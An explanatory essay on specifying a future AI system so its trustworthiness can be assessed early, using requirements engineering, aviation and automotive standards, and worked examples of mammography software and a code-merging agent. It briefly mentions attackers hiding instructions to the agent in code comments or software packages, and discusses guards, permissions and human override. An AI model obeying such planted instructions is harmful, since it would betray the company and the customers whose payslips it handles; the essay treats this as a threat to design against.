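# Specifying an AI system in advance so that its trustworthiness can be assessed

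## Why an early assessment needs an agreed description

People often have to decide whether an AI system deserves trust before it is finished. A hospital may sign a purchase contract, a regulator may clear a trial, or an insurer may set a price months or years before the product exists. They can examine only a description of the *target system*, the AI system as its builders intend it to be when it is finished and in use. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have assessed designs on paper for decades, and they largely agree on what such a description must contain and how much an assessment of it is worth. AI safety researchers have been drawing on their work.

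Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for cancers in breast X-rays. The vendor has a prototype and a plan, and the hospital asks two reviewers whether the finished product will be trustworthy. One says yes because she imagines a tool that marks suspicious areas after a radiologist has read the image, so the hospital is no worse off than before if the software misses something. The other says no because he imagines a tool that reads the images first and clears the normal ones, so no radiologist would catch a cancer the software missed. The reviewers may agree on every fact about the prototype, including its error rate. They could resolve their disagreement with a sentence stating who reads the image first, but not with more testing.

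That sentence belongs in the *target description*, the agreed written account of the target system, its purpose, its surroundings and its builders' claims about it. Without one, the reviewers are judging different products, so their verdicts do not contradict each other even when they differ.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness of a person or body to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it merits reliance for a stated task under stated conditions, whether or not anyone relies on it. People can trust a system for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service after the type's fatal crashes, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This gave people a reason to feel safe but no information about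 the aircraft. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) points out that it was irrelevant to regulators, though the public might well have taken it into account.

The "stated task under stated conditions" part of the definition matters because the same system can work in one setting and fail in another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door that opens when someone types a valid password. In an office where people keep their passwords to themselves, it keeps strangers out. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same door fails entirely. American aviation regulators have made this principle a rule. They certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and they look at software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby,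 2024) cites the rule to show that safety is meaningful only in relation to an environment.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful version of the idea for AI. It argues that all trust in AI is trust that some "contract" will hold, where a contract is any behaviour the user counts on, such as accuracy on a certain kind of case or equal performance across racial groups. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she believes it has this capability and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The paper gives the example of a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Nobody should trust it to be right in general, but if its correct answers cluster in one recognisable group of cases, a user who knows which group that is can rely on it there.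 The same model can therefore be trustworthy to one contract and not to another, which is why the paper insists that the contract be explicit.

Trust of this kind can still be misplaced. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction (2023)* notes that a person's belief in a contract may be unrelated to whether the system can fulfil it. Jacovi et al. call trust *warranted* when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, and they propose testing this by degrading or improving the system and checking whether people's trust changes. Trust that comes from an attractive interface fails this test because it would remain after the system was degraded.

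Nobody can run that test on a system that does not exist yet, but a reviewer can do something close to it on paper. The reviewer changes the description so that the software reads first instead of second, then checks whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the verdict was probably based on the vendor's reputation or on some other product the reviewer had in mind.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, define trust as a person's estimate at one time, t₀, of the probability that the system will display the behaviour *that person prefers* at a later time, t₁. This definition illustrates the hospital's problem. In an early assessment, t₀ comes before the system exists. If one reviewer says 95% and the other 40%, both may be right, because they are estimating the probability of different behaviours.

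### Environment, requirement and system specification

A description must let a reader reason from how the system works to what happens in the world. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, explains this reasoning using three terms. The *environment* is the people, equipment, data and organisations that the system acts on or that act on it. A *requirement* states an effect the system must have, or must not have, on that environment. A *system specification* states how the system itself must work to meet its requirements.

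Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, tie the three together. Write E for the facts about the environment that hold whatever the system does, S for the system specification and R for the requirements. Then a sound description satisfies

E, S ⊢ R

which reads: the environment facts and the specification together imply the requirements. S alone almost never does.

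Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. The system is a small computer wired to the turnstile. It can register a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. It cannot register a person walking in. So the first requirement, which amounts to

entries ≤ coins

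at every moment, is no use to a programmer as it stands, because it mentions something to which the computer has no access.

Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Every entry needs a push first, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone in, so entries never exceed pushes. It is therefore enough to guarantee that pushes never exceed coins:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The computer cannot make anyone insert a coin, so it has to prevent pushes instead. It can do this because, as long as unlock and lock signals alternate, visitors can push only between an unlock and the next lock. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push, so pushes come at least 760 milliseconds apart. These facts let Jackson and Zave write a specification that mentions only what the computer senses and controls.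 The computer must alternate its signals, never unlock while the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and lock within 760 milliseconds of the last paid-for push. For the second requirement, it must not lock while a coin is in credit, and it must unlock within 250 milliseconds of a payment.

If a maintenance crew then fits weaker damping, a second visitor can push half a second after the first. The computer still locks within 760 milliseconds and the software still passes every test against its specification, but somebody gets in free. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses a similar example about a city park and lists other unstated facts on which the argument depends: the fence is too tall to jump, the power stays on, and the coin box never fills up. When the implication fails, the designers can ask more of the system, establish more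 about the environment, or settle for a weaker requirement. Establishing more about the environment needs particular care, because an assumption is easy to add to a document but helps only if it is true.

In the hospital's dispute, both reviewers had the same S in mind, the same software marking the same images, but they differed over E. R can shift just as easily. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profitability, in which case the developers might legitimately recommend selling the land. They settle the question by starting with a list of the events in the world that the requirement concerns.

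An AI system's environment usually includes people, whose behaviour is harder to specify than hydraulic damping. Tate includes these people in his definition of trustworthiness. A system must dependably do well what its designers intend, dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and dependably be used correctly by the people meant to work with it. He reports that some AI systems for reading medical images helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice raised costs without improving detection, with worse outcomes for patients in some cases. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, in which case the experiments tested the software with the wrong E.

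### Verification and validation

A finished system can disappoint either because it doesn't match its description or because the description was wrong. *Verification* checks for the first problem and *validation* for the second. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, frames these checks as the traditional engineers' questions: did I build the system right, and did I build the right system?

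Easterbrook splits verification and validation into two checks each. Verification covers whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification, given the facts about the environment, satisfies the requirements. Validation covers whether the analysts have found all the relevant requirements and whether they have understood all the relevant facts about the environment. Only the first of these four checks needs a program, so an early assessment can start on the other three with a document. Validation is never quite finished, though, and it always involves judgement, because two competent people can disagree about whether an assumption about the environment is true.

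A failure of validation can kill people even when the software does exactly what its designers specified. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt overran the runway at Warsaw, and two people died. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so it was required to be available only while the aircraft was moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this, so the specification relied on pulses from wheel sensors and assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The aircraft touched down lightly on a wet surface, the wheels did not turn as expected, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, but the false assumption about the wheels, an error in E, was a major one.

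Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process for critical systems in eight steps, with an autopilot as the running example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the people and other systems involved.
2. They state the requirements as effects on that environment, such as holding altitude within some range.
3. They analyse hazards, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. An uncommanded downward pitch is one.
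4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the ordinary ones and set acceptable failure rates. One such rule for civil aircraft is that no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own (a fire suppression system can itself fail), so they repeat the loop until it settles.
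6. They write the system specification. If they come across a new danger while doing so, they report it and step 5 reopens.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble a safety case, a structured argument that supports the decision whether to put the system into service.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 produce most of the target description that this kind of assessment needs. Steps 3 and 5 can test that description before there is a system to fly.

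Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of step 7. They trace all of them to step 5, requirements validation, and often further back to earlier steps and to wider failures in the organisations concerned. Their example is the 737 MAX, whose crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in just one of those sensors. On their account, checking the code more thoroughly against its specification would not have prevented the crashes. A reviewer with a frank description of MCAS and the rule about single faults would at least have had the conflict in writing.

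The claim summarizes an industry's experience as seen by two people who know it well, and it is easy to read too much into it. Verification in aviation succeeds because companies do it slowly and at great expense, using methods that depend on understanding how the software works. Nobody understands machine learning in enough detail for this, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is why steps 6 and 7 are difficult for AI. So an AI project probably has both aviation's problem with descriptions and a verification problem that aviation has mostly solved. They find that even ambitious work neglects the first problem. "Guaranteed safe AI", a research proposal built around a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, covers steps 1, 4 and 7 by their count. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the safety case, which they consider the most important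 and failure-prone parts.

### What a verdict on a description can establish

The main product of an early assessment is a conditional claim that R will hold if the builders deliver a system that meets S and the environment is as E describes it. This is weaker than what most people want "trustworthy" to mean, but it is still useful because it identifies the two things that remain to be checked.

An assessor can also find that the claim is false, sometimes with little effort. Godfrey and his co-authors give the example of a railway crossing where the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close, so the design works only for trains slower than 20 metres per second. If the line carries trains at 30 metres per second, they arrive in under seven seconds, and an assessor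 can tell that the design is wrong before anyone builds the gate. They also ask whether cars and people already on the tracks would have time to clear, which the stated requirement doesn't cover.

Tate suggests replacing general talk of trust with a list of specific stakeholders (anyone who builds, buys, uses, regulates or is affected by the system), the claims each needs to see supported, and the level of confidence each requires. For example, a vendor worries about liability, and a regulator about compliance with the law. Comparing this list with a description of the system shows which claims have no support so far and what tests the project must plan. He also points out that each decision in a project needs its own argument. The case for letting a vehicle onto a test range differs from the case for certifying it for general use, so an early assessment can justify the first decision without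 justifying the second.

An early assessment cannot establish that the system, once built, will match S. For learned systems, S is also looser than it is for a turnstile. Godfrey and his co-authors observe that with AI the specification becomes informal, as E and R already are because they have to describe the real world. "The software marks at least 95% of visible tumours" may be a good line in a specification, but an assessor cannot tell from reading it whether a model that has not yet been trained will reach that figure. An assessor also cannot show that a description is complete. Easterbrook wonders what would happen if mice stowed away in the wheel compartment and used the wheels for exercise during the flight. One can always think of another such case, so the practical question is which cases are likely or harmful enough to design for.

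### Whether to assess early at all

The main argument for assessing early is that changes take less work then. While the hospital's product is still a document, moving the software from first reader to second means changing one sentence. Once the hospital has installed it and reorganised its radiologists' shifts around it, the same change requires a project. Tate adds that decisions about how people and machines share work are built into the hardware and software, and that later adjustments to training or the user interface generally cannot undo them. Easterbrook describes the alternative as a habit of leaving deficiencies to be fixed with software patches, which shifts the risk, late in the project, onto what is often the least understood part of the system.

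Easterbrook thinks developers who freeze their requirements early gain control over the project but risk delivering something useless, because the world has changed in the meantime. He also doubts that perfecting a description is always worth the expense. The expense is easy to justify for a large safety-critical system, but for many other products it may exceed the benefit, and a rougher description will do.

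A harder objection to answer is that, early on, people know little about what they are building or what they want from it. Easterbrook remarks that a user who sees a prototype will think of all sorts of new things for it to do; people discovered nearly all the most practical uses of the web after it existed. Zhu and colleagues go further, arguing that it is impossible to specify an AI system's goals, side effects and constraints completely and accurately because such systems act with some autonomy. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) add that most conventional processes assume requirements are fixed and complete before operation begins, and that a system that keeps adapting in use will violate this assumption.

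Yet none of them concludes that people should do without a description. Chance and colleagues still want a specification that is separate from verification and comes before it, with monitoring during operation to catch what design-time checks miss. Zhu and colleagues likewise call for continuous validation after deployment, and Easterbrook for a problem statement that its writers expect to revise. This seems right, within limits. Incomplete knowledge rules out an unconditional verdict of "trustworthy", but it weakens a conditional claim about a dated version of the description much less, and assessors can still find real contradictions in an unfinished description. The objection still mostly holds where the builders do not know what people will use the system for, because then there is hardly any E to reason from.

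## What the description must cover

To reason from a specification and an environment to a requirement, an assessor needs all three in writing, and what arrives is often a single paragraph. Suppose a company that sells payroll software plans to have an AI agent review changes to its code and *merge* them, which means adding them to the main copy from which the company builds its product. The engineering department sends this to the security team and the company's insurer:

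> An AI agent will review code changes and merge the safe ones. It will shorten waiting times without lowering quality. Engineers will stay in the loop, and the agent will follow the company's security policy.

Two readers could approve a description that says engineers are "in the loop" while having different products in mind. The phrase fits an agent that merges a change only after an engineer has read and approved it. It arguably also fits an agent that merges six hundred changes a day, as long as someone nearby can switch it off.

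A target description needs ten fields to tell such products apart: the decision the assessment will inform, the intended purpose and excluded uses, the users and affected people, the system boundary, the environment and operating conditions, the permissions and scale of deployment, foreseeable misuse, the properties claimed, the assumptions, and the period for which the description holds.

### The decision, the purpose and the people

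Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to define carefully which decision their argument supports, and to consider how critical both the decision and the system are. The payroll company might be deciding whether to try the agent for three months on a few minor tools, or whether to use it on the code that calculates wages. If nobody writes down which, a cautious assessor may reject a trial that could do little harm, or a lenient one may approve the trial in general terms that the company may later use to justify extending the agent to wages.

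The *intended purpose* is the use the provider states for the system, including its users and conditions. The word "review" in the paragraph could mean looking only for ordinary programming errors, or it could also include looking for back doors planted deliberately. These tasks are so different that evidence about how well the system does one is little help in judging how well it does the other. An explicit list of excluded uses matters because people act on what they think the system covers. If the security team believes the agent looks for back doors, it may stop looking for them itself.

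In its first objective for machine learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires applicants to list the people who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about their training. Some of the payroll agent's users may be other AI agents, since these may write much of the code it reviews. The final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers such users because it defines intended users as groups of people or information systems.

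The standard also has separate headings for directly affected parties and other interested parties. Without entries under these headings, an assessor will probably count only harm to people who use the agent, and miss harm to the customers' employees, who have never heard of it but whose payslips could be shown to a stranger.

### What is the system?

"What is the system?" is the first question Bloomfield and Rushby put to AI developers. They divide a system into a mechanism and its environment, though they admit that everybody, themselves included, calls the mechanism alone "the system". They argue against judging the mechanism alone because discussing safety requires discussing hazards, and the hazards are all in the environment. So nobody can check the claim that a model is safe until someone has described its environment.

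They do accept that a component can have qualities of its own, such as the good metal engineers expect in an aircraft part wherever it is used, or the disciplined coding and controlled versions they expect in software. But they find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns this general kind of quality and doesn't address the hazards of a particular use.

Their warning about boundaries follows from this. One cause of failure in complex systems, they write, is to draw the boundary around the "equipment", or in AI the "algorithm", and leave out the people and organisations that help to deliver the service. Suppose the insurer's expert draws it around the payroll agent's model, tests the model on a thousand old changes and finds that it spots errors well. Several things could still go wrong:

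- The test service times out, and the program that calls it treats the missing result as a pass.
- The agent's memory of earlier reviews contains a note that failures in a certain folder are harmless, which was true last spring.
- The engineer on duty approves two hundred flagged changes in an afternoon without reading them.
- The supplier replaces the model overnight.

The expert's test would have given no warning of any of these. Bloomfield and Rushby also put the delivery of updates inside the boundary, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, when a faulty security software update took down computers around the world.

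A narrow boundary can also make an assessment too harsh. When engineers can establish little about one component, they can add another to compensate, such as a *guard*, which is a simpler and better understood program that checks the first component's behaviour as it runs. An assessor who looks only at the model ignores the protection the guard provides. Apart from "guaranteed safe AI", none of the company or national AI frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had examined by late 2024 mentioned such arrangements. Those frameworks proposed adjusting the model itself.

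Whether a system includes its human overseers depends partly on the industry. EASA quotes a definition for airborne equipment in which a system is a combination of items arranged to perform a function, and one for air traffic management in which it is a combination of "procedures, human resources and equipment". Two assessors from these fields could agree to assess "the system" but disagree about whether that includes the staff.

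A workable rule is to specify everything inside the system's boundary and state an assumption about everything outside it. For an AI agent, the description should classify the model, its instructions, the surrounding software, the memory, the tools, the safeguards and the human overseers each as inside or outside. Any item left unclassified is a concern because nobody has promised anything about it.

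### Operating conditions

*Operating conditions* are the stated limits within which the system is meant to work. Engineers usually call them the *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road type, weather and time of day. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes an example from Confiance.AI, a French research programme, in which a model inspects photographs of welds for defects. Domain experts specified acceptable brightness, a rotation of the image between −30° and +30°, and a shift of the piece by up to 5 millimetres.

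The description must specify which photographs the model is meant to handle, including how far a weld may be rotated. An assessor can then check whether the test images include welds rotated by 25°, and the builders can write a program that rejects a photograph rotated by 40°. If the description is only "the model detects defects", it covers every photograph anyone might take, and an assessor has to guess which ones matter.

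A description sets operating limits because nobody can list every case the system might meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes this about driving situations. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) treats the design domain as part of a larger world that engineers cannot specify. The system will therefore sometimes end up outside its limits, and the description must cover how it detects this and what it does then.

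Two of EASA's points about these limits apply well to software agents. First, the acceptable range for one quantity can depend on the value of another. A payroll agent might handle changes of up to 400 lines, but only 50 if the change touches the log-in code. Second, EASA wants the description to include scenarios for degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected. If the description covers only normal operation, an assessor will approve the agent without anyone having considered how it behaves during an outage.

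*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI auditors have made little use of operating conditions, and proposes extending them from cars to AI systems in general, including models that handle both text and images. It offers a starting taxonomy whose categories include the application area. The idea seems sound, though the limits are harder to write for code than for welds. Lines of code are easy to count but a poor measure of how hard a change is to review.

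### Permissions, scale and misuse

The same model with the same instructions poses a different risk when it can merge a change than when it can only comment on one. EASA's guidance distinguishes between the *allocation scheme*, which is all the tasks that people could hand to the system, and the *allocation pattern*, which is the tasks it has at a given moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude can control the flaps, the thrust and several other things. It may only adjust speed during cruise, but it may use most of its controls during the initial climb. An assessor who watched only the cruise would underestimate what the system can do. EASA therefore classifies a system by its full capability and, when in doubt, chooses the higher level.

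The agency also distinguishes four degrees of human authority, which the phrase "in the loop" does not separate. Under *directed* operation, the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. Under *supervised* operation, the system takes some decisions itself, but the user can still intervene in every action. Under *safeguarded* operation, the user can override selected decisions when alerted. Under *non-supervised* operation, there is no user to override decisions. The payroll company's paragraph could describe any of the first three.

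The scale of use can change the verdict on an agent even when the agent stays the same. Suppose one merge in a thousand does some harm. At 60 merges a day, that is about one harmful change every three weeks, which an alert team can probably find and undo. At 600 a day, it is about three a week. Bloomfield and Rushby note more generally that minor risks may become intolerable when a technology repeats them on a vast scale. An assessor therefore needs to know the volume of merges as well as the error rate.

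Foreseeable misuse needs its own entry because the people who cause it often have no bad intentions. ISO/IEC's final draft defined it as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, engineers whose large changes have to wait for a human reviewer will split them into small ones to avoid the wait. According to a note in the draft, people in consumer safety increasingly use "unintended use" as a synonym for foreseeable misuse. The draft defined unintended use more broadly, as any use for which the system was not designed. Parties to an assessment should write down which meaning they are using.

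This definition leaves out attackers, since they are not intended users. An attacker might hide an instruction to the agent in a code comment. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for a description of the *threat actors*. Without it, one assessor will assume that everyone who submits code is honest, and another will assume that some of it comes from a hostile government.

### Claims, assumptions and dates

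The description should name each property being claimed and the operating conditions under which it must hold. "Without lowering quality" does not specify which property is meant. One assessor will look at how many errors the agent misses and another at how readable the code is after a year, and either may find what they hoped for. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA ties properties to conditions by asking for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The numerical pass marks can be set later, but the parties need to know what they will be measuring.

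The claims also depend on assumptions about the environment. For example, the payroll agent's safety might depend on the company's tests catching mistakes in who can see which payslip. If the description leaves this out, the assessor may take it for granted, and a colleague may later delete some slow tests without realizing that the agent's safety depends on them. An assumption is more useful if the description names someone who will check it.

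The last field is the period for which the description holds. Without it, people will go on citing a verdict after the description has stopped being accurate. EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze at approval, so that the model in use remains the one the agency assessed. An agent with a memory, or with a model that its supplier updates, can stop matching its description without anyone deciding to change the agent. An end date helps, and so does a list of events that end the period early. ISO/IEC's draft suggests reassessment when the intended use, the users, the data, the performance, the surroundings or the applicable law change, and calls for organisations to complete it before they make the change.

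### Cars, aircraft and impact assessments

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers write an *item definition* before they analyse hazards. The item is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a function of the vehicle, such as adaptive cruise control. The definition covers what the item does, where its boundary lies, and how it interacts with the driver, the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), already listed item definition first among the early tasks. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is now under revision. The German standards body's entry for the new Part 3, DIN's *Road vehicles*, is titled "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase".

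ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, but a learned system can cause harm without malfunctioning. Car makers partly address this with operational design domains and with separate work on the "safety of the intended functionality". Bloomfield and Rushby treat these two together as defining the region in which a vehicle stays safe.

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first asks for a *concept of operations*, a document that describes precisely how people will operate the system. It covers the users, their goals and tasks, scenarios from the user's point of view, the division of tasks between user and machine, the operating conditions, and the known risks. In one of EASA's examples, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the task is to descend. The AI controls speed, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. A separate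 functional analysis then breaks the system down to identify which parts use machine learning.

EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and uses *operational design domain* for those of the machine learning part. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* points out that the car industry uses the second term for the complete driving system or feature. A supplier to both industries could therefore give descriptions of two different things the same heading. EASA separates the terms because the conditions for a whole aircraft are not detailed enough to tell engineers which training data to collect. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to get from the operational domain to the operational design domain.

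These objectives come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which the aviation news outlet AIN (2024) reported on in March of that year. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA (2026) has since put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment until August 2026. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act.

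ISO/IEC 42005 starts from effects on individuals and societies. Organisations that follow it document the system's capabilities, purpose, intended and unintended uses, data and models. They also document the places and languages of deployment, the affected parties, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. The standard is the only one of the three written for AI in any industry, and the closest to a ready-made form for the payroll company. Its contents list has no heading for permissions or assumptions, so an organisation using it for an agent would have to add them.

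### How much detail is enough

A description has too little detail if two systems could both fit it and deserve different verdicts. The payroll company's paragraph fails this test in several ways. A description has too much detail if changing an entry could not affect anyone's verdict, because that entry restricts the builders needlessly. For example, if the company names a model version in December for a trial in March, it must either use an old model or reopen the description, even if none of its claims depended on the version.

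Systems engineers guard against this by separating the *problem space* (what properties a system needs) from the *solution space* (how to build it). *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) calls it good practice to keep the early analysis neutral about solutions and technology. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly object to writing safety requirements as constraints in a working prototype, since this raises implementation questions too soon.

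This advice needs an exception for AI, because some claims depend on a design choice. If the company claims that the agent cannot merge untested code, the strength of that claim depends on whether an ordinary program blocks the merge or the model is merely instructed not to merge it, so the description should include that choice from the start. It can mostly leave out the model's inner workings, provided that the builders can keep the system within limits that something simple can check. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, without knowing in detail what is happening inside it.

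### Fixed, bounded and open fields

Early in a project, nobody can fill in every field with a single value, and people ignore entries written as though this were possible. It is better to mark each entry with its status.

A *fixed* entry has one value, and changing it reopens the assessment. A *bounded* entry may take any value within a stated range, and the verdict must hold for all of them. An *open* entry is undecided, and it needs the name of whoever will decide it, a date for the decision, and a list of the claims that can't be assessed until then.

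Nuclear engineers handle bounded entries by choosing justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing for those. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough such events for AI. With learned systems, the end of a range also may not be its hardest point. For example, a 400-line change that renames a variable is easier to review than a 3-line change to the rules for who can see what. Assessors should therefore sample the middle of a range as well as its ends.

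The description must also establish how to treat anything it doesn't mention. ASAM OpenODD, a standard format for the operating conditions of automated vehicles, offers two modes for this, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains. *Restrictive* mode excludes anything unspecified, and *permissive* mode includes it. A description can use one mode throughout or set the mode for each attribute. If the payroll company lists two programming languages and an engineer submits a change in a third, restrictive mode sends the change to a person. Permissive mode would let the agent merge it, so an assessor would have to consider every programming language. Restrictive mode therefore seems the better default for an early assessment.

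Some ranges will be guesses at first. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts traditionally write operating conditions by hand early in development, and that this gets harder as systems become more complex. Conditions derived from data can capture dependencies that experts miss, and engineers can update them as new data comes in. But builders may reset the limits to include only conditions where the system happened to do well. Marking the original entry as bounded and dating any change to it at least makes this visible.

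### The code-review agent, described in full

Here is the payroll company's paragraph again, after its authors have worked through the fields. Restrictive mode applies throughout.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to run a trial from 1 March to 31 May 2027 on two collections of code: the internal reporting tools and the payslip website | Fixed |
| Intended purpose | Find ordinary programming errors in changes, and merge the changes that meet the merge rules | Fixed |
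| Excluded uses | Hunting for planted back doors; reviewing wage calculations; rating engineers | Fixed |
| Users | 30 to 50 engineers, each with half a day's training, and the coding agents they supervise | Bounded |
| Affected people | Up to 100,000 employees of customers, who read their payslips on the website | Bounded |
| Inside the boundary | The model, its instructions, its memory of past reviews, its tools, the merge gate (an ordinary program that enforces the merge rules), the log, the duty engineer | Fixed |
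| Choice of model | One version from an outside supplier for the whole trial; the head of engineering chooses it by 1 February | Open |
| Environment | An outside firm stores the code and runs the tests; users submit 80 to 100 changes a working day | Bounded |
| Operating conditions | Python and TypeScript; up to 400 changed lines, or 50 if the change touches log-in code; test service running; duty engineer at work | Bounded |
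| Outside those conditions | The agent may comment, but only the duty engineer may merge | Fixed |
| Permissions | Read the two collections, run tests, comment, ask the gate to merge. No access to customer data, and no power to change its own instructions, the gate or the tests | Fixed |
| Human authority | Safeguarded: the gate alerts the duty engineer, who can stop or undo a merge | Fixed |
| Scale | At most 60 merges a working day by the agent | Bounded |
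| Foreseeable misuse | Engineers split large changes to get under the limit; the duty engineer approves changes unread; managers rank engineers by the agent's comments | Fixed |
| Attackers | An outsider hides instructions in a software package that the company uses; the security team decides by 1 February whether to include dishonest staff | Open |
| Claim A | No change enters the main copy through the agent unless that exact version has passed the required tests | Fixed |
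| Claim B | The agent merges nothing outside the operating conditions | Fixed |
| Claim C | The agent misses no more programming errors than the engineers do now; pass mark to follow | Open |
| Assumptions | The outside firm reports test results correctly; the tests cover who may see which payslip; the duty engineer can review 20 changes a day properly. The head of testing checks all of these monthly | Fixed |
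| Period | Until 31 May 2027, or until anyone changes the model, permissions, merge rules or code collections | Fixed |

An assessor can now start assessing claims A and B, although the company has not chosen a model. Both claims depend on the gate, which an ordinary programmer can inspect, and on the outside firm's reports, not on how capable the model is. If the security team includes dishonest staff among the attackers, the assessor will also need to know who can alter the gate. Claim C has to wait because it depends almost entirely on the model.

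The company can also check the entries against each other. The 400-line rule does little if engineers split their changes, which is a prediction already in the description, so the gate should probably count related changes together. A larger problem is the duty engineer's workload. If the agent merges its full 60 changes on a day with 80 submissions, it leaves 20 for a person, which is the most the company assumes one person can handle. On a day with 100 submissions, it leaves at least 40. The company will need a second engineer on duty or a limit on submissions, and it can learn this before signing a contract with a supplier.

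## How disagreement about the final product undermines an early assessment

The security team and the insurer could both have approved the payroll company's original paragraph while picturing different agents, and neither would have had a reason to look further. This kind of false agreement tends to surface after the parties have signed the contract, whereas an open dispute prompts someone to ask what each side has in mind.

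Hidden disagreement about the product also makes it pointless to combine reviewers' verdicts. If three reviewers give one product 8 out of 10 and two others give a different product 3, the average of 6 describes neither product. Reviewers can have different products in mind because they picture different users, count different harms, disagree about what is part of the product, think of different versions, or use the same word differently. An assessor can often notice such disagreement by comparing the reviewers' reasons, even when their verdicts match.

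### The same test on different people

Suppose a test for a disease flags 90% of the people who have it (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of the people who don't (90% specificity). One reviewer imagines the test in a referral clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease because family doctors have already sent most healthy people home. Another imagines it in an app that people use on themselves, where 1% of users have the disease.

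| Per 1,000 people tested | Referral clinic | Self-screening |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Have it and get flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Don't have it but get flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flagged people who have it | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The last row is the test's *positive predictive value*. If p is the share of tested people who have the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

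A positive result is a good reason to act in the clinic, but when people screen themselves at home, it is wrong eleven times out of twelve. The test gives the right answer for 90% of people in both settings, so a reviewer who knows only that figure cannot tell the settings apart. A program that told everyone screening at home that they were healthy would be right 99% of the time. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy".

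This disagreement shows when reviewers accept the same error rates but differ over how much to trust a positive result. An assessor can reveal it by asking each reviewer how many of the next hundred people flagged will be ill, because the answer depends on who they assume is taking the test.

### Harms, boundaries, dates and words

Reviewers who agree about the users may still count different harms. One reviewer of the hospital's breast X-ray software might count only missed cancers. Another might also count women who have biopsies they didn't need, and radiologists who gradually lose their skill at reading images. The assessor should check whether one reviewer's reasons include a harm that the other's leave out. If both reviewers mention a harm but weigh it differently, they probably have the same product in mind and disagree about something else.

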